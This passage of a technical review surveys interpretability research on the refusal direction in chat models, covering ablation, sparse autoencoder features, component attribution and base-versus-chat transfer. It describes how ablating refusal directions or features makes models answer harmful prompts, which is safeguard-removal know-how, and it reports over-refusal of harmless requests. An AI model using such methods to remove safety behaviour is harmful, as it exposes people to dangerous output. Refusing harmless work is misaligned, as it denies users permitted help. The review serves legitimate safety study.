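Joad and colleagues also ablated a single safety-derived direction in Gemma and tested the model on 47 requests of each kind, all of which it normally refuses. After ablation, Gemma still refused 45% of the humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported requests and 34% of the incomplete ones, but between 0% and 15% of the requests in each safety category. Joad and colleagues conclude that the surviving non-safety refusals depend on components not captured by the safety direction.

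Ablating a direction learned from harmful requests removed 55% to 66% of Gemma's refusals of harmless requests, so part of that direction isn't specific to safety. The results for Llama 3 and Qwen are harder to interpret because the researchers reused the prompts that Gemma refuses, and the other two models may not have refused all of them before the ablation.

Another test used each model's own refusals and a direction computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts. In Gemma, ablating this direction removed 96% of safety and content-policy refusals but only 25% of the others. In Qwen-7B-Chat, it removed 92% and 76%, respectively. How specific the direction's effect is to safety therefore varies widely between models. It also depends on the direction and the prompts, since the two tests on Gemma produced quite different figures for non-safety refusals.

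The directions differ more in the reasons models give for refusing. All of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited the model's nature or limits when the humanizing direction was added, while 88% cited safety or ethics when the crime direction was added. The contrast is weaker in Qwen, where the humanizing direction still produced mostly safety refusals.

Joad and colleagues tested whether these differences come only from topic. They rewrote the prompts used to compute a safety direction, keeping their subject but inviting a refusal based on the model's abilities. A direction computed from the rewritten prompts raised the number of such refusals in Gemma from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewritings of safety prompts had no measurable effect.

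### Matched questions about knowledge and safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled topic and wording much more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four questions. One question in each set calls for a refusal because the model can't know the answer, one calls for a refusal on grounds of safety or privacy, and each of these has a harmless control. One set asks how to find a phone number:

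| | Should refuse | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| **Safety** | A resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

Existing chat models learned knowledge refusals and safety refusals from different and often undisclosed data, so a difference between the two refusal directions could come from the data. Son and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 on both kinds under one protocol, with knowledge refusals first and safety refusals second. Training Llama in the opposite order made it refuse 75% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, instead of 15%, and sharply lowered its general knowledge scores.

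The knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, across the three original models and their retrained versions. The similarities were slightly lower in the retrained versions than in the originals, so the shared training didn't create the overlap.

Son and colleagues define the common direction as the average of the safety and knowledge directions, and call the remainder of each its type-specific residual. The common part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the residual a length of 0.32 to 0.39. Squaring these lengths gives a share of 85% to 90% for the common part and 10% to 15% for the residual. But averaging would give a common share of 50% even if the two directions were unrelated. Projecting the safety direction onto the knowledge direction instead gives a common share of 49% to 63% and a residual share of 37% to 51%.

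Even this overlap may overstate how much the refusals share. In the phone number example, both controls replace an individual with an institution, so both subtractions include that change. The instructions for writing controls encouraged the use of public institutions for both kinds. The topics also include stalking, malware and weapons, where the model could still treat a question about an invented target as harmful. Son and colleagues ruled out shared templates as the explanation by comparing the similarity of the refused questions with that of the controls, but that check doesn't address either possibility.

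### Why the transfer runs mostly one way

Son and colleagues tested how interchangeable the two kinds of refusal are by training a simple classifier on the activations for safety questions and their controls, then using it unchanged on knowledge questions and their controls. It was right 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on knowledge questions was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The gap appeared in all six models and also when the researchers reversed the training order.

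Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more heavily on the common component, but their result could have another explanation. A question about an invented target probably produces a strong signal that the name is unfamiliar, and a classifier trained on such questions can do well by relying on that signal. It then fails on safety questions, which lack the signal. A classifier trained on safety questions has to use something else, and if it uses a general refusal signal, it will work for both kinds. The accuracies within each kind fit this account, at 95% to 96% for knowledge questions and 82% to 86% for safety questions. The classifier's threshold could also matter, because a threshold suited to one set of questions may put nearly all of another set on the same side.

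The two kinds of refusal differ most clearly in the last layers. There the common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "legal" and "privacy" from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to refuse and then specifying the grounds. The timing is less certain than the word associations, because they measured the late divergence without correcting for the usual growth in activations with depth, and because the classifiers could tell the two kinds apart much earlier.

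### Smaller overlaps in other comparisons

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, estimated a common direction without using any harmful requests. They computed one direction for questions with missing evidence, one for unsolvable mathematical problems and one for false premises, then found the direction that best fits all three. It accounts for 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with 33% if the three were unrelated. Its cosine with the usual refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across three models, so each of these two directions accounts for 6% to 46% of the other's squared length.

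Adding the abstention direction produced a different kind of refusal from adding the refusal direction, on the same harmless question. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 with the abstention direction added replied that no such person was on record. With the refusal direction added, it replied that it couldn't provide information on that. Across the three models, 87% to 96% of replies under the abstention direction cited a lack of knowledge or a faulty question, and 96% to 100% of those under the refusal direction cited safety. Each direction still produced its own kind of reply after Lim and colleagues removed its overlap with the other.

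Yet the two are causally connected. Subtracting the abstention direction also weakened refusals of harmful requests in all three models. First removing the abstention direction's overlap with the refusal direction reduced this effect in Qwen and Gemma but made no detectable difference in Llama.

Other studies found even less overlap. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, compared safety refusals with admissions of ignorance at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between their directions averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. Ablating the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while admissions of ignorance went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. This is compatible with the effect that Lim and colleagues found in the same model, because they intervened on the abstention direction and subtracted it, which can push activations further towards answering than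 ablation does.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used pairs of questions that differ in a single phrase, such as a real novel in one and an invented novel in the other. In Qwen3-4B, the direction for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.19 with the direction for fictional subjects and 0.09 with the direction for ambiguous questions. Subtracting the harm direction still affected answers about fictional subjects. When asked who played a character who doesn't exist, the model originally expressed uncertainty, but after the subtraction it named an actress.

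| Study | Non-safety refusals | Cosine with the refusal direction | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Questions about invented targets | 0.70 to 0.79 | 49% to 63% |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problems, false premises | 0.25 to 0.68 | 6% to 46% |
| Joad and colleagues (WildGuardMix direction) | Humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests | 0.28 | 8% |
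| Itai and colleagues | Questions about fictional subjects | 0.19 | 4% |
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.18 at most | 3% at most |

The choice of questions probably explains more of this range than the choice of model. The model explains little, since Lim and colleagues and Aaliyan both studied Llama 3.1 8B. Son and colleagues kept only questions that every model refused and controls that every model answered, so both directions include refusal execution. Itai and colleagues included questions about fictional subjects that the model sometimes answered, so their direction may represent the unfamiliar subject more than the refusal.

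Du and Hu (2026) found in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* that models often answer impossible questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined, even though their activations distinguish impossible tasks from possible ones. In models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the direction that separates impossible from possible tasks was nearly at right angles to the safety refusal direction. A direction based on whether the model's reply acknowledged the problem was also nearly at right angles to it, so selection by behaviour can't explain everything. Pointing out an invalid calculation may be a different act from declining a request.

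### Cones of refusal directions

The decomposition above assumes one common direction and one remainder, but there may be several directions of either kind. Wollschläger and colleagues describe refusal as occupying a cone. Starting from unit vectors *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λ negative and at least one above zero

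In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between *b*₁ and *b*₂. Adding more of any direction in the cone is supposed to make refusal more likely, and ablating that direction is supposed to stop refusals of harmful requests without affecting replies to harmless ones. Negative values of λ would let one vector counteract another.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that meet a stricter condition than being at right angles. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the model's activity along the other unchanged, including in later layers. They found several refusal directions that come close to meeting this condition, which supports the view that refusal has more than one mechanism. However, they trained the cones and the independent directions only on harmful and harmless requests. A cone could contain one vector that controls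 every kind of refusal and another that controls only refusals of harmful requests, and the training would not distinguish them.

### How much of the refusal direction is safety-specific

In most of these comparisons, more than half of the refusal direction's squared length is not shared with other refusals. The main exception is the matched set from Son and colleagues, where the unshared portion is about 37% to 51%. These percentages are upper limits on the safety-specific part, because they also include any differences in topic or style that distinguish the harmful prompts but don't affect refusal.

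The shared part has more influence on whether a model declines than its size suggests. Ablating a safety direction removed more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals in one test, although the overlaps measured in that model were mostly modest. In all three of the models Lim and colleagues tested, subtracting the refusal direction without its abstention component weakened refusals of harmful requests less than subtracting the whole direction. The strongest evidence against this influence is Aaliyan's ablation, which removed most safety refusals but no measurable share of the others. Most likely, the remainder makes up most of the direction and largely determines the reason a model gives, while the decision to decline depends on both parts, in proportions that differ between models.

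A training experiment suggests that the two parts also differ in how much they lead models to refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divided the refusals in safety training data into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of the reason. Models trained only on the explanations were about as safe as models trained on full refusals, and they refused fewer harmless requests. The stock statements had encouraged models to rely on superficial cues. Kim and Kim varied the training text, not the directions, but their result is consistent with a common component that is easy to trigger by mistake and a safety-specific one that depends more on what complying with the request would do.

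## Splitting the direction into learned features and model parts

The comparisons so far split the refusal direction into concepts that researchers chose in advance, such as harm recognition or refusal in general. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split it without that choice. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, from a model's activations. If the refusal direction is a sum of a few features, each one is a candidate component, even if nobody had thought to test for it. Another approach is to split the direction by model part, tracing it to the attention and MLP blocks that write it.

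### Training a dictionary of features

Researchers pick one layer of a language model and record its activations while the model reads a large body of text. For each activation *x*, the SAE computes a list of strengths, one per feature, and then rebuilds the activation from them. In the standard form, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses, the two steps are

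*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The first step is the encoder. *W*ₑ is a matrix, *b*ₑ is a list of offsets, and σ is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature's strength can be zero but never negative. The second step is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's vector *d* by its strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset *b*. Training adjusts all of these numbers, step by step, to reduce a quantity such as

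|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. The penalty pushes training towards vectors that each capture something common in the text, because a few of them are then enough to rebuild the activation for any one token. Without it, the SAE could rebuild activations very well from vectors that mean nothing in particular. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each activation. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries of 65,536 features and allows 100 to be active at a time.

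The features this process produces have no names, so researchers or another language model look at the passages on which a feature is strongest and write a short description of what those passages have in common.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Because the refusal direction *r* is a difference between two averages, an SAE splits it directly. Averaging the decoder's equation over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracting, cancels the offset *b* and leaves

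*r* = Δ*f*₁*d*₁ + Δ*f*₂*d*₂ + Δ*f*₃*d*₃ + … + *e*

Here each Δ*f* is a feature's average strength on harmful prompts minus its average strength on harmless ones, and *e* is the part the SAE does not reconstruct. The sum can include thousands of features, most with tiny Δ*f*, so researchers look for a shorter sum that closely approximates the full one.

Galichin and colleagues begin by keeping the *k* features with the largest positive Δ*f*. They then choose new weights *w* for these features, none below zero, to minimise

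|*r* − (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ)|²

This fit is called non-negative least squares. The features need new weights because the few that are kept must compensate for those left out. Keeping the weights non-negative matches how the SAE combines features. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) applies the same fit to single activations, keeping the features the encoder chose and correcting only their strengths.

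The last step is a causal test. Galichin and colleagues ablate the rebuilt vector on harmful prompts, add it on harmless ones, and compare the effects with those of *r*. Joad and colleagues average the vectors of selected features instead of fitting weights. As controls, they use random vectors and averages of the same number of randomly chosen features.

Studies report the quality of the fit as a normalised error, a cosine similarity or both. At the best fit, each determines the other. Let *v* be any weighted sum of features and *s* a positive number that scales it. The squared error is

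|*r* − *sv*|² = |*r*|² − 2*s*(*r* · *v*) + *s*²|*v*|²

It is smallest when *s* = (*r* · *v*)/|*v*|². Putting that value back in gives

|*r*|² − (*r* · *v*)²/|*v*|² = |*r*|²(1 − cos²θ)

where θ is the angle between *r* and *v*. Dividing by |*r*|² shows that the normalised error is 1 − cos²θ. Non-negative least squares always reaches this best scale, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves them all non-negative. For *r* = (4, 3) and a single feature along the first axis, the best weight is 4, the leftover is (0, 3), and the normalised error is 9/25 = 0.36, which is 1 − 0.8².

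So the squared cosine is again the share of *r*'s squared length that the features account for. With 64 features, Galichin and colleagues reached a cosine of 0.51 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and reported an error of 0.738, which matches 1 − 0.51² up to rounding. The features therefore miss nearly three quarters of the direction's squared length. When the weights come straight from the encoder, the error can be larger than 1 minus the squared cosine, because the rebuilt vector may have the wrong length.

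### Dictionaries that miss refusal

An SAE learns only features that help it reconstruct activations on its training text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found that the choice of training text matters a great deal for refusal. They trained four SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B, a very small model, two with activations from the chat model and two with activations from the base model. In each pair, one SAE learned from the Pile, a general text collection, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens. On text like their training data, all four explained 79% to 81% of the variance in the activations.

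Despite that near-tie, the SAEs differed greatly on refusal. Of the two SAEs for the chat model, the one trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction much more closely. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than the conversation SAE did with one. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

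The two chat-model SAEs also split the direction into different things. These are the features with the largest Δ*f* in each, with descriptions that Kissane and colleagues wrote after a brief look at examples:

| SAE trained on | Δ*f* | Where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.55 | Template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| | 0.92 | The same, often when the request is sexual |
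| | −0.79 | Template tokens after a harmless request |
| The Pile | 1.18 | Template tokens, often after a reply |
| | 0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| | −0.84 | Template tokens after a harmless request |

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is common in the Pile but harmful requests are rare, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by using one for them. The Pile feature closest in direction to *r* was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", which fits this explanation. The first two conversation features illustrate another problem, feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. A sexual request seems to activate a specialised version of the more general feature. The third row's value is negative, so non-negative weights would discard that feature even though its absence is informative.

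Ablating the single conversation feature closest to *r* reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly more than ablating *r* itself, so in this model one feature could account for the direction's causal effect on refusal. But Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE of each kind, and didn't systematically test whether the replies were competent or whether other abilities suffered.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect of the training text in a larger model. A public SAE trained on general text rebuilt Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and further training on conversations raised this to 0.98. Even when the reconstruction is scaled to fit as well as possible, the unexplained share falls from 26% to 4%.

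### Harm features that feed refusal features

Features at the layer where *r* is strongest can show what it contains, but its causes lie in earlier layers. A gradient can help to find them. Let *R* = *x* · *r̂* measure how far the activation at the end of the prompt extends along the refusal direction. The gradient ∇*R* at an earlier layer is the change there that would raise *R* fastest. For a feature with vector *d*, the score

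*d* · ∇*R*

is therefore the approximate rise in *R* for each unit of that feature added. Summing the score over the prompt's tokens ranks every feature in the dictionary, and adding the top ones to the prompt's activations tests whether they really cause refusal.

This method gave easily interpretable results on three requests that Gemma 2 2B's chat model normally answers. The top features included sexual content and domination for a request about hugging someone, infectious disease for a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and scams for a question about getting a client to pay. Adding one of these features made the model refuse, often for a reason related to the feature. With the infectious disease feature added, for instance, its response included a warning about creating a dangerous pathogen. Features with strongly negative scores for the hugging request concerned greetings and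 friendly gestures. The requests were hand-picked to lie close to the border between answering and refusing, and the method seems to work less well elsewhere. The score also ignores whether a feature is active, so it can show which features would make the model refuse if they were active, but not which ones actually cause a refusal.

Yeo and colleagues dealt with this by including the features' actual strengths. They worked with the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and began with the ten features at each layer whose vectors were closest to *r*. For each feature, they estimated how much it contributes to refusal as

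effect ≈ (∂*m*/∂*f*)(*f*′ − *f*)

where *f* is the feature's normal strength on a harmful prompt, *f*′ is its strength after ablation of the refusal direction, and *m* compares the probability of a compliant first word with that of "I", which often opens a refusal. An inactive feature whose strength doesn't change gets a score of zero. They kept the 20 features with the largest effects. Skipping the first filter led them to irrelevant features in Gemma, such as ones for creativity or programming syntax, because so many things can influence a single word.

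They then repeated the search for seven categories of harm, including fraud, violence and adult content. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and Yeo and colleagues called these refusal features. They called the rest harm features. To test whether one group drives the other, they multiplied the strengths of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt:

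| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features after reversing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Fall after reversing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of "I" after reversing harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall after reversing random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The random set was a hundred times larger than the set of harm features. It needed to be large because most random features are inactive on any given prompt, and multiplying an activation of zero by −3 changes nothing. The result is good evidence that features tied to particular harms feed into a smaller group of features that act later and more directly on refusal.

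The names of the two groups call for more caution, because this method would count a feature for harm in general, which would appear in all seven categories, as a refusal feature. The search would also miss a harm feature at right angles to *r*, since every feature had to lie fairly close to *r*. Results on disguised requests give some independent support for the names. When a disguise worked on Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker than on a plainly worded version of the same request, but the harm features were only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker, so there the disguise also hid much of the harm.

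### Features that stay silent until others are gone

A fixed list of features may not be enough to describe refusal, because removing one feature can activate another. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied the same two models. For each prompt, they looked for a set of features whose removal turns a refusal into an answer, starting with features close to the refusal direction and discarding those that had little effect on the probability of "I". Removing the remaining features produced harmful answers to 70% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. The sets included 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, which suggests that Gemma's dictionary divides refusal among many more features.

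Of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Removing a feature means setting its strength to zero, so removing an inactive one should make no difference. Yet when Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the intervention, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Removing the active features must have switched on some of the inactive ones, which then helped restore the refusal. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

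The simplest causal test, ablating one feature at a time, can miss features that are redundant in this way. If either of two features is enough to produce a refusal, the model still refuses when only one is ablated, so both look irrelevant.

It is less clear what the silent features represent. In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues report that 74% of Llama's silent features became active on special formatting tokens, nearly always the one that marks the beginning of the text. Llama processes text from left to right, so a feature that activates on the first token can't be a backup detector of harm in the request that follows, although the model can use it when processing later tokens. Its activation may partly reflect the disturbance that the intervention causes. In Gemma, the silent features were active on a wider range of tokens. Strengthening them on the first token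 made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful, and strengthening them further made it refuse to discuss the topic, so they have some connection to refusal.

### Why a dictionary's split is one of many

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can rebuild activations along a single direction without error, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't single out one set of features. For example, two features of length one that lean 60 degrees away from *r̂* on opposite sides add up to exactly *r̂*, because their sideways parts cancel. A second pair that leans away in a perpendicular plane has the same sum. All four features have a cosine of 0.5 with *r̂*, but features from different pairs have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other.

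The example also shows how removing a feature can mislead. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves half of *r̂* plus a sideways vector of length 0.87, which was cancelled out while both features were active. Any change in the model's behaviour could come from losing half of *r̂* or from the sideways vector that remains.

Real dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share barely 30% of their features. A component that appears in one dictionary may therefore be partly due to chance, and it is more convincing if several separately trained dictionaries contain it.

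*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no method that aims only to reconstruct those activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. This makes it hard to separate recognising harm from refusing in a well-trained chat model, where the two nearly always occur together. The clearest feature that Kissane and colleagues found was active both at the end of harmful requests and just before refusals, so we can't tell from its description which of the two it represents.

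Descriptions are unreliable in other ways. Most features in the sets Prakash and colleagues found had automatic descriptions about programming or punctuation, perhaps because of the text used to generate the descriptions. The researchers also sorted Llama's features by the categories of harmful prompt that activated them, then asked three people to assign categories using each feature's description and the examples that activated it most strongly. The majority's answer matched the sorting only 13% of the time. Several features that people had labelled "none" were active across every category of harm.

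A plausible description doesn't show that a feature matters either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ranked the features in a direction that separates a model's refusals from its wrong answers. The top features included ones for hedging, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of the top features produces the opening word that carries the direction's causal effect. Yeo and colleagues guard against this problem by choosing features for their effects before reading the descriptions.

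### Which model parts write the direction

Splitting the direction by attention and MLP blocks avoids the choice of a dictionary, because the model's design fixes what the blocks are. Because the residual stream is a running total, the activation at any layer is exactly the sum of the initial token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The same holds for averages and for differences between them:

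*r* = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + …

Each term is one model part's average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. The part's contribution to the direction is

α = (*r*ᵢ · *r*)/|*r*|²

and these contributions add up to exactly 1, with no unexplained remainder. Unlike a squared cosine, a contribution can be negative, which means that the part writes against the direction.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used this structure to find out how many parts are enough to account for the direction's effect. Instead of ablating *r* from the residual stream, they ablated it from the outputs of individual blocks before the layer where the direction works best. They started with all the blocks and repeatedly dropped the one that made least difference, first to how far activations extended along *r*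 and then to the rate of harmful replies. They also tested the parts they had dropped. Both effects below are relative to ablating *r* from the residual stream at that layer:

| Model | Parts kept | Share of upstream parts | Effect of ablating in these parts | Effect of ablating in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
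| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Keeping 28% to 48% of the upstream parts preserves 88% to 101% of the effect. In Gemma and Phi, the other parts do almost nothing by themselves. In Qwen, they have about a third of the full effect, so refusal there is more redundant. The parts kept in Gemma are almost half of the total, so they are "sparse" only in a loose sense.

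The contributions of the selected parts add up to only 50% to 63% of *r*, which is less than their share of its effect. One likely reason is that α counts only the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, while ablation removes everything a block writes along *r*. The MLP blocks generally write towards refusal on both kinds of prompt, so most of their output along *r* cancels in the subtraction. The largest contributions come from the attention blocks, which respond more selectively to harmful prompts. Two MLP blocks in Qwen have negative contributions, yet leaving either out of the ablation would have lowered the rate of harmful replies by about ten percentage points.

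Redundancy complicates this split as well. Ablating the direction in all but one block of the starting set had almost the same effect as ablating it in the whole set, whichever block was spared. At more than half of the later steps, two or more blocks were practically tied for removal. When Siu and colleagues broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 parts appeared in every run for a given model, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. The rate of harmful replies varied by less than three percentage points across runs, so different lists of parts work about equally well for each model, though they share a stable core.

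Ablating *r* in all upstream parts of Phi-4-Mini lowered its score by 22 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 28 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Ablating only the largest coordinates of *r*, and only in the selected parts, lowered neither score by more than two points. Much of what the other parts write along Phi's refusal direction therefore seems to serve general abilities.

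In these models, the largest 51% to 54% of the direction's coordinates hold 95% of its squared length. This is roughly what chance would give, since the figure is 55% for a long vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It is therefore weak evidence for Siu and colleagues' additional claim that the direction is concentrated in particular coordinates. Their control, a randomly rotated version of *r*, had little effect on refusal, but a random direction would be expected to have little effect even with all its coordinates, so this doesn't show that the original coordinates are special.

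Individual attention heads give a finer split than whole blocks. Son and colleagues found that most heads contribute little to the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals, while a small group contributes much more. Locating a head doesn't show what information it carries. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors added to Gemma 2 2B affect later layers mainly through MLP blocks and the information that attention heads pass along. When translated into words, the top heads' output concerned both harm and refusal, so even splitting the direction by head can leave the two mixed.

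## Does the base model already have the refusal direction?

The refusal direction could come from post-training, or it could already exist in the base model. Researchers can test this by computing a direction in one model and using it in the other. The two best-known studies that did so seem to contradict each other. One concludes that some base models already refuse through the same direction as their chat versions, and the other concludes that the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model. Much of the conflict arises because the studies ran different tests.

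### Three tests

Let *c* be the chat model's refusal direction and *b* the same harmful-minus-harmless difference computed in the base model. As before, *ĉ* and *b̂* are these vectors scaled to length one.

| Test | What researchers do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Measure how far the base model's activations extend along *ĉ* | Harmful and harmless prompts already differ along the chat direction |
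| Backward transfer | Add *c* to the base model's activations, or ablate *ĉ* from them | Addition: the base model responds to the direction by refusing. Ablation: the base model's own refusals depend on it |
| Forward transfer | Add *b* to the chat model's activations, or ablate *b̂* from them | What separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model also controls refusal in the chat model |

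Reading is the weakest test because it changes nothing in the model. The base model might separate the prompts along *ĉ* without ever using the difference. Success also requires very little overlap between the two directions. On the prompts and at the position used to compute *b*, the average gap between harmful and harmless activations along *ĉ* is

*b* · *ĉ* = |*b*| cos θ

where θ is the angle between *b* and *c*. Any positive cosine gives a gap, and even a small gap is easy to see if the activations within each set vary little along *ĉ*.

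The two transfer tests can also give different answers for the same pair of models. Backward transfer depends on how the base model responds to a refusal signal supplied from outside, while forward transfer depends on what the base model itself does differently on harmful prompts. The results could therefore differ if a base model responds strongly to a refusal signal but rarely produces one itself.

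### Reading base activations along the chat direction

Arditi and colleagues ran the reading test on four pairs of base and chat models, using samples of 128 harmful and harmless instructions. They put a line break after each instruction and recorded the activation there. The base models' activations had high cosine similarity with the chat direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones, much as the chat models' activations did. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

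The result doesn't show what the base model represents along that direction. The line break comes right after the instruction, close to the position where Zhao and colleagues later found that chat models' activations group by whether the instruction is harmful rather than by whether the model will refuse. The base models also received the instruction alone, with no sign that an assistant would reply, so the input did little to make a refusal likely. The shared signal is more likely to be harm recognition than a refusal signal, or it may just reflect the topics and vocabulary that distinguish the two sets of instructions.

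### Base models that refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models often refuse harmful requests, though Arditi and colleagues had assumed they do not. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, in a format that labels the user's turn and the assistant's. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals were selective.

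Kissane and colleagues then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute directions in both the base and chat models. Adding a direction from either model made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and could also make them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the chat direction from the base model removed nearly all of its refusals. The base models' own refusals therefore depended on the chat direction, which is the best evidence that part of the refusal direction in these two chat models came from their base models.

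The results for LLaMA 1 7B were more complicated. Kissane and colleagues included it because its pretraining text predates ChatGPT, so it could not have learned to refuse by copying ChatGPT's replies. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals, but with the base model's own direction these were often "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. Ablation failed to stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, ablating the chat direction worked but ablating the base direction did not, which is a failure of forward transfer. LLaMA 1 also wrote poor replies in general, sometimes just repeating the instruction, so the difference from Qwen and Gemma may come from its limited ability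 rather than the age of its training text.

After a reader questioned whether these were pure base models, one of the researchers tried Pythia 12B, whose pretraining text is the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them once the researcher added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and doesn't mention harm. Many of these refusals were again incompetent. Ordinary pretraining can therefore produce some refusals, but how often the model refuses depends heavily on whether it has a description of an assistant to continue.

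Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for the parts of a base model that produce its refusals. They trained a mask that selects under 1% of the parameters, all in MLP blocks, so that the selected part would write refusals by itself and the rest of the model would answer harmful requests. They then tested the result on requests from a different collection:

| Base model | Refusals of harmful requests | With the selected part disabled |
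|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 0% |

Disabling random parts of the same size had a much smaller effect. Pretraining alone set these weights, so the experiment supports the view that base models contain machinery for refusing. It is weaker evidence of how that machinery is organised. The training explicitly rewarded the rest of the model for giving harmful answers, so the fall to zero partly reflects the design of the search. Repeated searches in the same model also selected sets that overlapped by only 26% on average.

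### The base direction in the chat model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, concentrated on forward transfer. Their main experiment used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's chat model (Instruct), and a Tülu 3 model that a separate project made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each version they computed a direction from AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The figures are refusal rates:

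| Model | Test | No intervention | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
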